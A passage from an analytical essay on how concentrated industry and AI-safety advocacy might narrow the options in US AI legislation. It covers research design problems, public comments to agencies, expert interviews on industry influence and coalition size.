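Advocates focus on bills that have a serious chance of passing. A bill that nobody expects to pass may keep all six tools because its opponents don't bother to remove any. So bills that attract concentrated advocacy could lose more tools even if the advocacy had no effect.

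States also differ in ways that affect both advocacy and bargaining. Desouza and Barda Picavet (2026) report in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* that richer states have more failed AI bills, and that highly educated states tend to introduce more ambitious and complex bills, which divide the groups with a stake in them. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* links one pattern of heavy AI lawmaking to Democratic-leaning voters and a population that is not ageing. Such states could have both more advocacy and harder negotiations without one causing the other.

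Bills that start with more tools can also lose more of them. Suppose every legislature drops half the tools in any AI bill. A bill with six tools would lose three, and a bill with two would lose one. That two-tool difference matches the one in the invented comparison, even though advocacy didn't cause it. Researchers should therefore compare bills that started with similar tools and had similar chances of passing.

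Sponsors who drop demands before introducing a bill would cause the opposite error. A sponsor might draft a bill with six tools, expect a fight, introduce it with four and end with three. The public record would show a loss of only one tool. If bills in states with dispersed advocacy also lost one, the estimated effect would be zero, even though the sponsor had already dropped two tools before introduction.

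*The Power of Economic Interests*, a study of Congress, makes a broader version of this criticism. Most research takes the agenda as given and finds that interest groups have surprisingly little influence. This approach misses any influence groups have over which problems legislators take up.

Copying between states could hide an effect too. If legislators in the second group adopt a compromise text from the first, their bills might also narrow to three tools. The comparison would then show no effect, even though the coalition had reduced the options everywhere. Researchers could use only bills settled before the compromise text became public, or treat all bills that share a text as one case. California, New York and Illinois might then count as closer to one case than three.

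Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, found that state lawmakers moved away from sweeping AI frameworks in 2025 and towards narrower bills centred on transparency. The comparison would remove this national trend from the estimate only if it affected both groups of states equally. If states with strong advocacy had also been the most likely to attempt sweeping frameworks, their bills could have narrowed more for that reason alone.

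Failed bills create a different problem because they leave sparse records. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues analysed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that most never reached a floor vote, with referral to a specialist committee the main barrier. If a bill with six tools dies in committee without amendments, its last text still has all six, so a researcher could record no narrowing even though the whole bill failed.

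Counting it as zero would be just as misleading, because most bills fail, whatever their subject. Researchers should calculate the result both ways and distrust a finding that appears only one way.

### What drafts and interviews could add

Process tracing can help where the statistics are weak. Researchers reconstruct one decision from dated evidence and check each possible explanation against it. If a bill loses its audit requirement, they would check whether the sponsor had wanted audits, who asked to remove them, and whether that request came before the change. They would also look for evidence from the time of the sponsor's reasons, and for other causes, such as a cost estimate or an objection from the governor.

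Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be a good case to study. According to DU CAID's history of the state's AI laws, legislators "significantly narrowed" the bill before passage under pressure from the technology industry. This may be right, but "narrowed" could mean that the bill lost tools, covered fewer companies or imposed lighter duties. Only the first is narrowing in the sense used here. To show that industry caused it, a researcher would need the successive drafts and evidence of why the sponsors changed them.

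Published drafts of a bill show which provisions were dropped and roughly when. Unpublished drafts could also show which demands the sponsor abandoned before introducing the bill, and private messages might explain why. Leaked messages are useful because people write more frankly to colleagues than to the public. But leakers choose which documents to release, so a researcher who has only one side's papers could easily exaggerate that side's influence.

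Legislative staff can say what their employer would really have accepted, which is the hardest part of the bargaining range to observe, but they may want to protect their employer or make themselves look important. Interviews would be more reliable if researchers spoke to staff on both sides, preferably before the outcome was known, and checked their answers against documents.

Staff may also be wrong about what persuaded them. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of examining its arguments, and tests this with congressional staffers in a simulated lobbying campaign on health policy. If the theory is right, a staffer might sincerely remember being persuaded to drop liability by a good argument when the letter's signatories had persuaded them. Researchers could test this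 for AI by giving staff the same argument with different signatories.

### Comments to federal agencies

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines a closely related question, whether groups that comment on AI policy broaden or narrow the choices before federal agencies. It uses political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who favour a particular policy and present evidence that narrows the options, and honest brokers, who present evidence that broadens them.

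The researchers collected 13,698 public comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files where agencies gather responses to proposed rules or requests for information. They removed comments shorter than two pages, near-copies from mass campaigns and some other material, which left 2,664 comments. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. In a test, it found about 80–90% of the citations that human annotators had marked.

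The table compares the number of sources that different commenters cited with the number that businesses cited in comments of the same length.

| Type of commenter | Citations compared with businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

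Businesses therefore supplied less evidence. This is a problem for the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by giving them more technical material than anyone else can match. Trade groups also cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so a company's comment may leave out evidence that its trade group provides.

Tran and colleagues interpret businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers. The first label may well be right, but citation counts can't establish either one. A campaign group could cite 50 sources that support a ban and none that support an alternative, while a company could describe three workable options from its own experience without citing anything. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed.

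They also could not measure whether the evidence changed any rule, because many of the dockets have not led to one. An agency may also refer to a comment without following it. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. To measure narrowing, researchers would have to list the options in each agency's first proposal, note which ones each comment supported or opposed, and see which survived.

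In these comments, 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions, so the concentration was not confined to industry or to its critics. A regulator who relied heavily on any of these commenters might see a narrower range of evidence than the number of citations suggests.

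Companies also ask for more evidence before governments act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that such requests can delay regulation, as they did for tobacco and fossil fuels, but warn against treating everyone who makes them as one camp. Their argument suggests a test of motive. Disclosure and incident reporting would produce much of the missing evidence, so a company that wants more evidence should be more willing to support them than licensing. If it opposes them as strongly as licensing, it is more likely to be seeking delay.

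### Interviews about industry influence

Interviews can reveal influence that never appears in a public comment. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks, some of them in Europe.

Experts in 15 of the interviews identified agenda-setting as a way for industry to influence policy, and those in 13 identified direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Influence through academia came up in ten interviews, and companies' control over information in nine. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know more than their opponents. Focusing on those details could narrow negotiation by leaving out people who care about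 the policy but can't join a technical argument.

One expert said that many elected officials interpreted Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 plan to donate to candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The expert described this perception but did not identify a bill that any official had dropped.

Wei and colleagues' interviews are consistent with the study of public comments in one respect. Nine experts described companies withholding information from officials or releasing it selectively, while only one described companies overwhelming officials with it. If companies mainly influence policy by withholding information, it makes sense that their comments cite fewer sources.

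Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Capture is therefore hard to identify, because it requires a judgment about the public interest and the experts suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation. Narrowing is easier to test because researchers only have to determine which laws stopped being possible, without deciding which would be good.

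The interviews show what informed people believed about influence, but they don't measure how often it happened. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of possible methods of influence, which may have prompted some of the answers. The researchers did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models, and they finished before the fight over SB 1047 and the founding of the AI super PACs.

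Their questions were also only about industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), had the same focus. It examined news articles from around major AI events for 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Leach, too, looked for industry-dominated ideas when she first sorted the Senate testimony. This focus is reasonable in research on companies, but it can't show whether AI safety advocates use the same methods or have similar effects. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who have negotiated with both sides the same questions about each.

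### Do broader coalitions pass more bills?

If concentrated advocacy makes agreement harder, broad coalitions might make it easier. In an analysis of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2024, bills with larger coalitions were much more likely to pass, as were bills whose sponsor was aligned with the governor. The sponsor's party alone made little difference. Khan and colleagues similarly found that agreement between the parties decided whether AI bills became law.

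Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026), in *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, studied bills on all subjects from 1973 to 2025. In both chambers, bills with more cosponsors were more likely to pass, but Pereira and colleagues don't claim that the cosponsors caused it. Commemorative and symbolic bills, which few people oppose, tend to have some of the largest coalitions. Legislators may also join a bill because they expect it to pass, so these results don't show that adding supporters to a weak bill would get it passed.

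A large coalition may still draw mostly from one party. In the House, the smallest groups of cosponsors had the most even mix of parties, while groups of a few dozen were the most partisan. Pereira and colleagues also found that a legislator's past work with a bill's existing cosponsors was a better predictor of joining than past work with its sponsor. An AI bill whose first supporters all come from one party may therefore keep attracting legislators from that party, even if its sponsor wants support from both.

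In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, the political scientist Geoff Lorenz describes a study in which he separated size from diversity among the interest groups that lobby Congress. He used the groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014 to examine which bills congressional committees chose to consider.

Committees favoured bills whose supporters represented many industries and causes. Larger coalitions did less well than smaller ones, other things being equal, and donations from the groups' political action committees made no detectable difference. Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can pass. Support from different kinds of groups suggests that a bill will appeal to many kinds of legislator.

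Ten technology trade groups with equal budgets would score 0.1 on the concentration index, and so would a mix of ten equally funded unions, churches, companies and child-safety groups. If researchers instead grouped organizations by the interests they represent, the trade groups would score 1 and the mixed coalition much less. Lorenz's findings suggest that the index based on interests would better predict whether a committee takes up an AI bill.

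In Lorenz's study, the diversity of a bill's supporters mattered more when different parties controlled parts of the federal government, as they will from January 2027. An AI bill supported only by safety groups, or only by technology companies, may therefore find it even harder to get a committee's attention in the next Congress. But diverse groups may also gather around bills that were already easy to pass, so the study doesn't prove that recruiting them would help a difficult bill.

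Whether a bill passes is also a poor measure of whether negotiation narrowed. SB 53 passed after losing its audits, while SB 1047 reached the governor with four tools and failed. A researcher who counted only laws would call SB 53 a success for negotiation and SB 1047 a failure, even though SB 1047's final version had more tools. A broad coalition might pass a bill because its members agreed to drop everything that divided them.

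### Findings that would count against the claim

If concentrated advocacy narrows negotiation, bills with a higher concentration index should lose more options than bills with similar total spending but a lower index. The lost options should also be the ones that the dominant coalition opposed. If companies concentrate their lobbying on liability but legislators drop incident reporting, that lobbying is an unlikely explanation.

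The same evidence should count for or against both sides, even though they usually rule out different laws.

| Question | Industry | AI safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| What would narrowing look like? | Legislators who were open to liability refuse to discuss it after companies organise | Legislators who were open to a disclosure-only law refuse it after advocates organise |
| What would suggest another cause? | Liability disappears just as often where companies are divided or absent | Disclosure-only laws fail just as often where advocates are divided or absent |
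| What would suggest that advocacy widened the range? | Companies offer a new concession that makes a stricter law acceptable | Advocates accept a weaker law in exchange for something else |

The order of events could also rule out an explanation. If a sponsor dropped liability from private drafts before any company knew about the bill, and wasn't anticipating opposition, the companies' later campaign can't have caused the change. If legislators rejected a disclosure-only law before safety advocates got involved, the advocates didn't cause the rejection.

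The return of audits in Illinois is hard to interpret. It counts against a permanent narrowing, but the claim that concentrated advocacy narrows negotiation also predicts that more options will stay open where industry is divided, as it was in Illinois. A better test would look for states where a united industry fought audits and lost.

For AI safety advocates, the equivalent test is how they respond to a bill that meets their stated objections. If they add conditions and legislators who had been ready to agree pull back, the advocates may have narrowed the range of possible agreements, unless they were responding to something new, such as a more dangerous model.

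Finding no difference would count against the claim only if the study was large enough to detect one. Suppose a comparison of a few states estimates that concentrated advocacy removes half a tool from each bill on average, but the uncertainty ranges from a loss of three tools to a gain of two. That result would be consistent with both a serious narrowing and a substantial widening. The same estimate with an uncertainty of a quarter of a tool either way would be much better evidence that any effect on the number of tools is small, though sponsors could still have dropped others before introducing their bills.
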